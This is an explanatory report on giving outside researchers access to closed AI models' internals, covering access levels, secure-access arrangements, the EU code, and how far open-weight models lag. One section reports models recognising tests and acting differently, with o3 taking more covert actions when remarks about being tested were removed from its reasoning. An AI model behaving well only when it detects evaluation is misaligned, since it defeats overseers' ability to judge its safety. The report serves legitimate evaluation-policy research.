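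The more serious weakness is that universities depend on others to train the models. In March 2026 Microsoft hired Hanna Hajishirzi, who led OLMo, and Ai2's former chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Ai2's main funder had come to prefer applied projects to expensive model-building. The chair of Ai2's board acknowledged that a nonprofit funded by donations struggles to compete with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, according to a Chinese-language news report by 陳, *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*. Ai2's interim chief executive promised to honour its commitments to Nvidia and the National Science Foundation, which are part of a $152 million project. Ai2 announced another series of fully open releases on 30 November 2026, so the work has continued, although several of the people who built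 it have left.

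## The case for letting outside researchers into closed models

Companies now cite evidence from a model's internals when they explain why they think the model is safe to release. Anyone checking that evidence has to experiment on the same model, not an open one. Supporters of outside access argue that a company can allow such experiments without publishing the weights, by keeping the model on its own machines and controlling what outsiders do there.

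### Why tests from the outside are losing value

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a joint post by Apollo Research and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, makes the most urgent version of the argument. Apollo tests models for deception. If a model behaves well because it has recognized the test, as Sonnet 4.5 may have done, it can look harmless to an evaluator who sees only its answers.

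Apollo and OpenAI tried to measure how thinking about being tested affects o3, an OpenAI model, by editing its written reasoning partway through a task. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them. Ordinary customers can't edit a model's reasoning, so they couldn't have run this experiment.

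Reasoning also shows only what the model writes down. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, but probes and a tool that puts activations into words found signs 6.5% of the time that it was aware of being tested without saying so. When Anthropic steered this model and Opus 4.6 against such awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outside researchers could not repeat either measurement.

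Apollo Research therefore asks companies to give external evaluators access equivalent to what their own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that the external evaluators don't need it. This is hard to argue with, because a company that steers its own model to get believable test results would struggle to show that external evaluators don't need steering too.

Apollo is an evaluator that works with all the frontier labs, so it would benefit from the rule it proposes. Its o3 experiment also supports only a more limited kind of access than white-box, because the researchers edited text and did not use the model's activations. The case for access to activations depends more on the Mythos Preview figures, which come only from Anthropic. Experiments that give auditors different levels of access are a better test of how much the internals help.

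### From a wish list to access levels

The earlier proposals for outside access focused on research. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers for their 2023 report, including 25 on interpretability. Fourteen of these studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine studied open models, and two combined several kinds of access. None relied only on a commercial interface. One researcher said in an interview that for interpretability "you'd need everything".

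Another interviewee explained why open models weren't always a substitute for closed ones. GPT-4 could easily keep track of variables, for example when a user says that $x$ stands for a certain word and then keeps using $x$. The large open models of the time struggled with this, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that could barely do the task.

Interpretability researchers needed the most access of any group in Bucknall and Trager's report, but the research interface it recommended leaves out model internals. The interface would offer output probabilities, stable model versions, further training and families of related models, which is very little of what interpretability researchers needed. Bucknall and Trager considered weights and activations too sensitive to include, and the methods that use them too new.

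Casper and colleagues applied the argument to audits in 2024, proposing that auditors could run any analysis on a model while it stays on the developer's servers. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) matched particular interpretability methods to levels of access and examined how to secure each level. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues, including Casper and Tlaie, proposed three standard levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities. The last row below shows what each level would mean for interpretability.

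| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers, written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards | Output probabilities, further training on the evaluator's data, responses of safety filters | Activations and gradients, to read and change; training towards the evaluator's own objective |
| Information | Outline of training topics, system prompt, statements about internal tests | Detailed descriptions of internal tests, tool settings | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
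| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Interpretability | Reading the model's reasoning | Measuring how prompt changes shift output probabilities | Probes, patching, steering, dictionaries, circuit tracing |

The middle level, AL2, is less clear than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues include viewing activations in their general definition of grey-box access but not in their list for AL2. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but includes some activations in AL2. Two companies could therefore both promise AL2 while only one gave outsiders the activations they need to train a probe.

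Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. They describe AL3 as experimental and wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company.

### Running the experiment on the developer's machines

Suppose a university group wants to run the capital-cities experiment on Claude. It writes the code and tests it on a mock-up with the right format and meaningless numbers, a step that Bucknall and Trager take from a proposal by the privacy group OpenMined. The group sends the code and prompts to Anthropic, which checks them and runs them on the machines that hold the weights. At each layer $l$, the program copies the activations for Italy into the run about France and records the change in the model's score $m$ for the answer "Rome":

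$$\Delta m_l = m\big(h_F^{(l)} \leftarrow h_I^{(l)}\big) - m\big(h_F^{(l)}\big)$$

The group gets back only the values of $\Delta m_l$. If the program patches one word per layer in a hypothetical 60-layer model, that is 60 numbers. The activations for a ten-word prompt would be 4.8 million numbers, at 8,000 per word in each layer.

Steering works in much the same way. The researcher supplies pairs of prompts, and the program computes the direction and returns only the steered answers. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can also train a probe without seeing the activations. The program could fit the probe to labelled prompts and return the probe's accuracy on new ones.

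Dictionaries and circuit tracing are harder to fit into this arrangement. To interpret a sparse autoencoder's features, someone has to read many examples of text that activates them, so the company would need to let researchers browse the dictionary on its servers. A circuit map shows how the layers connect. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought any such interface would reveal a lot about a model's architecture, including the number and size of its parts. A company could obscure these details by giving each layer's position as a rough fraction of the model's depth, but this would be less precise.

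A bigger limitation is that researchers often don't know in advance what they want to measure. They look through activations until something seems odd, then design a test. An interface that returns only summaries works well for running the test, but makes it hard to notice anything odd in the first place.

### On-site work and clean rooms

On-site work avoids this problem. A researcher using the company's computers in the company's building can read raw activations, train a dictionary, trace circuits and perhaps search the training data without any of it leaving. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this arrangement but call it "currently unfeasible", because no international body oversees AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material, and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. These obstacles apply to compulsory inspections across borders. A company in San Francisco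 could still invite a professor from Berkeley, and Tlaie and Farrell agree that voluntary visits could start now.

A clean room is a stricter version, in which researchers enter an isolated physical or virtual workspace without their own devices and take out only what the company has approved. Charnock and colleagues mention similar arrangements in other industries, such as escorts, staff screening and on-site rooms for reading documents. Researchers can run any experiment that the room's tools and computing power support. The drawback is that a company that approves everything leaving the room also has some control over what researchers can publish.

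### Computing on hidden data

Several technologies could reduce how much outside researchers and companies have to trust each other. Tlaie and Farrell consider trusted execution environments the most promising. These are sealed areas of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The researcher wouldn't see the weights, and the company wouldn't see the researcher's prompts, so it couldn't train its model to pass them. In principle, a sealed area could run any experiment that the ordinary interface can. Tlaie and Farrell say nobody yet knows whether the technology can handle models with billions of weights.

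Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In theory, researchers could use it to patch an encrypted model, but Tlaie and Farrell say the method is far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs can only show that a reported result is correct, without revealing the data behind it. They don't make new experiments possible, and it isn't clear that they work for models this large.

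For now, a simpler check is probably more useful. The company can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, and someone independent can confirm that the tested and released models both match it. Without this check, an outsider who sends code to the company can't be sure which model it ran on, and the company could secretly substitute a better-behaved version.

### What developers object to

The most serious objection is that the model could be stolen. Hurel and colleagues, with support from Google, consulted 39 experts from labs, evaluators and the security field, and rated the risks of each kind of access. They rated reading a model's internals as high-risk for theft and accidental exposure, and changing them as high-risk for tampering, disabled safeguards, misuse and access that continues after it should have ended.

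These ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, combine kinds of access that an interface can separate. "Reading" covers both copying the weights and looking at activations, and the high theft rating comes from the copying. "Changing" covers both retraining the model and patching it, but a patch lasts for one run and can't leave a hidden flaw behind. Their example of accidental exposure also involves weights. In 2023 Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. If the researchers had only been able to run experiments on Meta's servers, they would have had no weights to leak.

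Bucknall and Trager warn, however, that someone with comprehensive access to activations could work out the approximate weights. A company would therefore have to limit how much information researchers can extract, log each request, and close accounts when a project ends. Outsiders could still run many experiments under those limits, but fewer than the company's own staff.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, especially when an evaluator works for several of them and may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and giving each person only the information their role requires. Tlaie and Farrell add that such agreements shouldn't weaken protections for whistleblowers. These measures may satisfy an auditor who reports to the company or a regulator, but they are less help to an academic, who needs to publish. Bucknall and Trager admit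 that their own conditions for sharing sensitive information could limit publication.

A malicious outsider could also use a model with its safeguards removed to plan a cyberattack, but evaluators would already get that version at AL1. Many interpretability projects could use the ordinary version, and the company could withhold the one without safeguards unless a project needs it.

Supervising visitors takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The model may also change so much during the evaluation that the version tested differs from the one customers get. Charnock and colleagues propose standard terms and a staff member to coordinate each evaluation, but they don't estimate the cost, so it is hard to tell whether companies are right to complain about the burden.

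The objection that interpretability is too immature to justify the risk of outside access is much weaker now that Anthropic uses steering and probes to judge its own models before release. It was reasonable in 2023, when Bucknall and Trager raised it themselves. Anthropic could still argue that its staff know how to use these unreliable tools on Claude and visitors don't, but that would be a reason to train the visitors.

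### What the European code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal right of access. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show it another way. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip this if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

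The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely. Appropriate practice can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On their reading, a signatory must provide at least AL1, which allows almost no interpretability work.

Others read the code more generously. Hurel and colleagues say signatories commit to giving external evaluators access to internal components where appropriate. Apollo Research notes that the code lists activations and gradients among the things in-house evaluators may need, and wants official guidance to extend this to outsiders. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models itself, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. If the Commission decides that the state of the art includes activations, companies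 that rely on the code would have to take AL3 much more seriously.

Industry groups resisted even the general requirement. When the third draft appeared in March 2025, the law firm Slaughter and May reported that some of them called its external risk assessments "burdensome".

### Auditors and researchers need different things

An auditor usually has a fixed question about one model and a few weeks to answer it. Someone doing open-ended research may spend a year on a question that changes along the way, and needs access to the same version of the model throughout and permission to publish whatever they find. The European code and the three access levels are written for auditors. The code asks signatories to let external evaluators study models after release, but Charnock and colleagues read this as access to versions with fewer safeguards and to written reasoning. That access doesn't include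 activations.

There is no clear public example of a lab offering open-ended research access to a closed model's internals. Bucknall and Trager mention an OpenAI programme for researchers, but it subsidised use of the commercial interface. Michaelov and colleagues, writing in 2026, know of no provider that exposes internal states. Access agreements can be confidential, so private arrangements may exist, but a researcher without the right contacts can't apply for one.

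In the open programme Bucknall and Trager sketch, a board independent of the company's own research would judge each proposal, and researchers would get deeper access as they earned more trust. Decisions about whom to trust could favour well-known groups in countries friendly to the company's government.

### Small models built like the large ones

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring any lab that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have a similar architecture and 0.5–5% as many weights, or 5 to 50 billion for a model with a trillion. It would be trained on the same data and then trained to imitate the large model's outputs. Anyone could download it and run any experiment that needs weights and activations, without the lab's permission or a time limit.

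Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the direct cost of an analog with 8 billion weights at $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. That looks far too low if the analog uses the same data. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. With 8 billion weights and the roughly 4 trillion tokens used for OLMo's second generation, that is about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, one processor would need about 133,000 hours, but the estimate allows only 5,700 for this step. At their price of $12.29 an hour, training would cost about $1.6 million, which a frontier lab could still afford.

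It is less clear whether the analog would be informative. Upadhyay and three colleagues say early in the paper that safety findings transfer "reliably" from small models to large ones, but later list doubts about this among the proposal's risks. The largest models in the steering experiments they cite have 8 billion weights. All four work at the startup Martian, and one led some of those experiments.

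The proposal also has a timing problem for audits, because the lab would release the analog after the large model is already in use. It suits open-ended research better, though it would give researchers less information than a fully open model. Suppose an analog of Opus 4.6 tended to answer English prompts in Russian. Outside researchers could find this habit and trace its mechanism, but they couldn't search the training data for the faulty examples, because the lab would only have to publish a general description of the data.

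## How far the models studied outside lag behind those in use

Upadhyay and colleagues would give labs one to three months to publish a small analog of each frontier model. Companies that release open-weight models already come close to that schedule without any rule. Yet interpretability papers often describe models that are years behind, so the time open models take to catch up can't be the main reason. It helps to separate three delays:

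- The open-weight lag is how far the best downloadable model trails the best closed one.
- The dictionary lag is the time between a downloadable model's release and the release of dictionaries for it.
- The research lag is how far the models in papers trail the best downloadable ones.

### The open-weight lag

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For each day $t$ from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open model $o_t$ and looked back for the most recent day $s$ on which the leading model of the time, $c_s$, was not significantly better:

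$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \max\{\, s \le t : P(o_t > c_s) \ge 0.05 \,\}$$

Edwards and Emberson estimated $P$ by redrawing the benchmark results many times, recalculating both scores each time, and counting how often the open model came out ahead. They treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous rule. When they instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

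The rule can change the measured lag. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release the previous November, so on best estimates Kimi was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (148–159 for Kimi and 151–161 for Gemini), and the 5% rule could count the two as level.

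Edwards and Emberson list two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models. Interpretability researchers at a lab can study a model months before customers see it, as Anthropic's researchers did with early versions of Opus 4.6, so outside researchers are further behind them than behind the lab's customers.

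*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on a different index. It measures the lag from the day a public closed model first reached the open model's score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is always shortest at launch, since it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka's launch-day figures for other major releases include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model.

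The lag also depends on the skill tested. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applied a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, the open model that scored highest on it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so it has widened a little on the general index. In cybersecurity it seems to have narrowed. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

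All of these figures apply only to people who can run the model they download. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate for open models, put the general gap at 4.4 months in September 2026, but also said that most people who download the best models can't run them. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for it lists at least 64 processors, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. Many university groups choose their models from those last two categories.

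### The dictionary lag

A dictionary describes the activations of the model it was trained on, so a new model generally needs new dictionaries. Outsiders can train their own, but many rely on the sets that developers publish. Two of the main sets are Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), for the Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Model family | Models released | Dictionaries released | Dictionary lag | Next generation |
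|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | About nine months | Gemma 4, 2 April 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16–25 February 2026 | May 2026 | Two to three months | Qwen 3.6, from about 1 April 2026 |

The Qwen dates come from Epoch AI's table of models and refer to the versions Alibaba hosts, so the weights may have come out on slightly different days.

Neither set stayed current for long. Gemma Scope 2 covered the newest Gemma generation for 104 days, and Alibaba had started releasing Qwen 3.6 before Qwen-Scope came out. Other tools also arrive late. When Anthropic published natural language autoencoders for open models in May 2026, one of those models, Gemma-3-27B, was about 14 months old.

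A published set of dictionaries may also leave out the largest model in a family. Gemma Scope 2 covers every size of Gemma 3, but the largest Qwen3.5 model in *Qwen-Scope* has 35 billion parameters, while the flagship has 397 billion. The loss in capability may be small here, because Epoch scores the hosted versions of the two models at 144.9 and 146.1. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 in April 2025. On best estimates, someone who started using the new Qwen dictionaries in May 2026 was studying a model more than a year behind the closed frontier, even though the dictionaries were only two or three months late. The dictionaries for the 35-billion-parameter model also describe its base version, before Alibaba trained it to work as an assistant.

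### The research lag

The main evidence about which models researchers study is a survey by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues for *NNsight and NDIF*. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research and kept 184 papers. They removed anything published before 2019, surveys and other works without experiments on models, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or models that were not transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models).

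For each paper, they took the model with the most parameters and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. They used two public leaderboards and averaged the scores when both listed the model. A few models, mostly relatives of Google's early language model BERT, had no score, so the researchers estimated one from models of similar size.

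Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model larger than one that scored below 40%. The gap in size also grew. In 2019–2020 the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues accept that part of the gap reflects an earlier shortage of capable open models. They attribute many researchers' continued use of weak models after better ones appeared partly to the difficulty of running large models. They built a service to solve that problem, so they had a reason to favour this explanation. Their survey's sample came from a review's reference list, which favours older work because papers need time to collect citations. A paper from early 2023 also probably describes experiments on models from 2022. But the survey counted only the largest model in each paper, which makes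 the field look more up to date than it was.

The survey describes the field up to 2024, and a comparable count for 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. The nearest is *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of studies on what language models know about syntax, which covers work up to July 2025. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in its database, and BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT together account for 62%. All four date from 2018 or 2019. But the review covers one specialised topic and pools many years of work, and the number of papers peaked in 2022, so it can't show which models researchers were choosing in 2025.

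Individual papers suggest that the habit has continued, though a few examples can't show how common it is. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (June 2025) studied two sizes of GPT-2 and a version of Llama 2 that was nearly two years old. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026) examined how language models count characters, using Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, all released in 2024. Epoch gives the paper's largest model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a score of 119.5, compared with 126.0 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. So Gemma 2 was roughly three years behind the best closed models when the paper came out, and the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones accounts for perhaps half a year of that.

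Hardware explains the size of these models better than it explains their age. The character-counting experiments ran on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model needs about 18 gigabytes whether it dates from 2024 or 2026, and Alibaba had released the similarly sized Qwen3-8B in 2025. Researchers may stick with older models because their software supports them, earlier papers used them, or the project started long before publication. Switching to a newer model of the same size would often be an easy way to reduce the research lag. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024, pointing to mid-sized but capable models such as Yi-34B, and the Qwen3.5 scores now strengthen the case for that advice.

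Outside access would therefore close only part of the gap. If Anthropic opened Claude's internals to universities, the groups given access would no longer be held back by the lag between open-weight models and those in use. Access would do much less for researchers who already have better models available and don't use them.

### What waiting costs

Outsiders can't study how a model does something until they have a model that does it, which is the clearest drawback of the lag. The researcher who told Bucknall and Trager that open models struggled to keep track of variables had to wait a long time for a better one. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Llama 3 405B is also far too large for most university groups to run on their own.

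Outside researchers got access to models that write out long reasoning sooner. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek-R1 became the first highly capable open reasoning model. Bau and colleagues observed that interpretability researchers quickly began studying it. Outside researchers could now patch and steer a model in the middle of a long chain of reasoning, although the mechanisms they found in R1 may differ from those in o1.

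Open models took somewhat longer to catch up on extended tool use. UK AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. On short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. UK AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it includes few scenarios and its results don't show whether a model failed at hacking or at planning. Even so, outside researchers who wanted to study how a model keeps track of a goal over dozens of actions had a much better one to work with after June 2026.

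It is harder to say when open models caught up on evaluation awareness. Rather than wait for that, Hua and his collaborators trained their own test-aware models so that they could steer them. But this could not show whether a frontier model had become test-aware through its ordinary training.

A four-month delay is a far bigger problem for an audit of a particular model than for research on how language models work in general, which can take years. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 at intervals of 73 and 70 days. An outsider who waits four months for an open model to match a release such as Opus 4.5 will usually begin the experiment after Anthropic has released a successor.

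### What small models are good for

Researchers who study small models have a good case when they reply that they are building methods, and that a method doesn't need the latest model. Small models are cheap enough to train many times from different random starting points, called seeds, which shows whether a result is a quirk of one training run. No lab is likely to train a frontier model many times for this purpose. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used ten seeds of a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and compared 20 points in training. It also used GPT-2 models that came with five seeds each, but left out one seed because of a known fault in one of the runs.

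Researchers can also develop a method on a small model and then try it on a newer one. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of how GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B handle true and false statements, then ran the same experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments all used the same software library, but many of the original scripts needed significant changes before they would run. The increase in size was also small, from 6.9 to 8 billion parameters, so a method that works on both models could still fail on one a hundred times larger. Google DeepMind argues that some behaviours appear only in larger models, and gives this as a reason for covering Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters.

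Some newer methods need a capable model. A natural language autoencoder, for example, relies on a copy of the model under study to write its descriptions. GPT-2 Small probably could not write useful descriptions, so researchers who work only on models like it could not have developed the method.

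## Whether findings on open models hold for closed ones

When a university group works out how Gemma or GPT-2 does something, the finding helps people understand Claude or ChatGPT only if it also holds for those systems. If such findings usually do, outside researchers need little access to closed models, because they can study an open one and draw conclusions about both. Otherwise, much open-model research is less informative about the systems in use, and the case for giving outsiders access to closed models is stronger.

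People mean different things when they say a finding carries over, and they sometimes cite evidence for one as if it supported another:

- A method carries over when the same procedure works on a new model. Researchers can train sparse autoencoders on both Claude and Gemma, for example.
- A kind of mechanism carries over when another model solves the problem in the same general way, perhaps with different parts. Induction heads are the standard example.
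- A specific feature or circuit carries over when a researcher can match particular directions or attention heads in one model to counterparts in the other.
- A safety conclusion carries over when a claim such as "this model behaves well partly because it recognises tests" is true of both models.

### A test that needs only output probabilities

*Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski and his colleagues at Meta, presents a way to test part of this without seeing a closed model's internals. The paper examines how well an open model can serve as a surrogate, a stand-in that researchers study to learn about a closed model. Some commercial interfaces report the probabilities of the most likely output tokens. On a true-or-false question, these probabilities reveal one number about the model's internal state.

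Let $z$ be the model's final list of activations for a prompt $x$, just before it answers. The model also stores a vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and it calculates the probability of each token like this:

$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{z \cdot u_t}}{\sum_s e^{z \cdot u_s}}$$

The sum on the bottom is the same for every token. It therefore cancels when a researcher subtracts the logarithm of one probability from the logarithm of another:

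$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v$$

The direction $v$ separates "true" from "false" inside that model. The difference $\ell$, called the log-odds, is the projection of $z$ onto $v$, multiplied by the length of $v$. An outsider can calculate it from the two probabilities without knowing $z$ or $v$. (The researchers actually add up several spellings of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE", which makes the equation approximate.)

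To find out which parts of a prompt the answer depends on, the researchers delete one sentence at a time and measure the change:

$$\Delta \ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i}) = \Delta z_i \cdot v$$

$x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without sentence $i$, and $\Delta z_i$ is the change in $z$ from removing that sentence. If a model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, $\ell$ is about 2.2. If deleting a sentence then makes the two answers equally likely, $\ell$ falls to 0 and the sentence gets an attribution of about 2.2.

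Chlenski and colleagues then compare models in four ways. Each score is a squared correlation, $r^2$, which ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The results below are medians for BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages.

| Type of fidelity | What the researchers correlate | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The two models' log-odds on each prompt | 0.67 (open with closed) |
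| Attribution | The two models' attributions for each deleted sentence | 0.40 (open with closed) |
| Mechanistic | The same internal signal in both models, here average attention | 0.90 (open models only) |
| Cross-level | An open model's average attention with another model's attributions | 0.002 (open models predicting all others) |

The study covers 11 models. The researchers ran five on their own hardware: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They reached the other six through commercial interfaces and called them closed: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models.

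Similar attention patterns may not mean that two models work the same way, though researchers often treat them as a sign that they do. Attention weights show how much a model draws on each earlier word. On BoolQ, the patterns were nearly identical across open models but showed almost nothing about which sentences pushed an answer towards "true" or "false".

That comparison is slightly biased against attention, because attributions can be negative and attention weights can't. When the researchers ignored the sign of the attributions, average attention explained about 20% of the variation in how much each sentence mattered. They also averaged over every attention head and layer, which would hide the effect of a single important head. So the near-zero score doesn't show that circuits fail to carry over.

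### Agreeing on the answer

A prediction score of 0.67 overstates how good the predictions are. For Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, the score is 0.66 across all prompts. Among prompts with the same correct answer, it falls to 0.42 for one answer and 0.35 for the other.

The pooled score is higher because both models usually get the answer right. Suppose two models each score around +5 on true statements and around −5 on false ones, with random variation either side. Plotting one model's scores against the other's would give two clusters far apart, so the overall correlation would be high, even though you couldn't predict one model's confidence from the other's within either cluster.

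Attributions mostly avoid this problem, because subtracting one log-odds value from another removes whatever they share. When the researchers kept only prompts that both models answered correctly, and separated true answers from false ones, the median prediction score across all 55 pairs of models fell to about 0.2, while the attribution score was 0.51–0.56. The paper's most quotable result, that models give the same answers but often for different reasons, therefore depends on how the researchers group the prompts.

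The pooled prediction score is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs of models that score well on it also tend to score well on attribution.

An attribution score of 0.40 is moderate agreement. Random variation between runs doesn't explain why it isn't higher, because repeat runs of GPT-4o were consistent enough that an open surrogate could in principle have reached 0.95. Some of the agreement is trivial, since deleting the question tends to move every model away from its answer. When researchers delete only sentences from the passage, the open-to-closed score is 0.365, and very little of that agreement is trivial. An open model's attributions then account for a little over a third of the variation in a closed model's. For single words the score is only 0.13, so a surrogate is much better at identifying important sentences than important words.

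### When a surrogate can be trusted

The average combines prompts with very different rates of agreement. Chlenski and colleagues sorted prompts by how strongly Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most important sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. Guessing would have matched on 29% of the top third, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched on 63%.

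This check is practical because a researcher can run it on the open model alone. Qwen's confidence in its answer can't replace the check, because Qwen's most important sentence matched those of the six hosted models no more often when its confidence was high.

The surrogate, Qwen, did worst when a hosted model got an answer wrong and Qwen got it right, which is where a safety researcher would most want help. In these cases, the two models had the same most important sentence only 40–49% of the time, even in the group of prompts where Qwen was otherwise most reliable. When both gave the same wrong answer, they matched 66–80% of the time. An open model can help explain a closed model's mistake if it makes the same mistake, but a researcher has to find such a model first.

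### What the study leaves out

All four sets of test questions have fixed answer options. The study doesn't cover long answers, written reasoning or tool use, where most of the worrying behaviour described so far has appeared. Deleting sentences also shows which inputs matter but not how the model uses them. Two models could depend on the same sentence but process it through different circuits. Chlenski and colleagues say that their test may not suit claims about circuits.

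The closed models are also old or small by current standards. No Claude or GPT-5 model appears, because their interfaces don't return output probabilities. Three of the six "closed" models are Llamas with public weights, so half of the 30 open-to-closed pairs don't involve a closed model. The researchers called these Llamas through an interface, in at least two cases because they lacked the capacity to run them.

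Anyone with enough hardware could download Llama 3.1 70B, trace its circuits, and check whether higher attribution scores go with more similar circuits. If so, outsiders would have better grounds for using the scores to judge how similar a closed model's circuits are.

### Shared features

Several recent studies use open models to look directly for internals that different models share. *What, Where, and How* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the features in two separately trained dictionaries have no built-in correspondence. Feature 500 in a Gemma dictionary, for example, is unrelated to feature 500 in a Qwen dictionary, and matching features after training works for only some of them.

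A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one set of features for two or more models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) explains that each feature has a separate set of weights for each model, and that researchers compare the sizes of these weights to tell shared features from model-specific ones. A feature with large weights in one model and near-zero weights in the other is probably specific to the first. But *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that a common training penalty for keeping features sparse can make shared features look specific to one model.

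The best evidence that models share features comes from Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*. They trained one dictionary for four open models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into strengths for the shared features, and its own decoder, which turns the strengths back into activations. All four models process the same text and jointly determine which features are active. But in about half the training steps, one randomly chosen model determines this alone, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with a single model.

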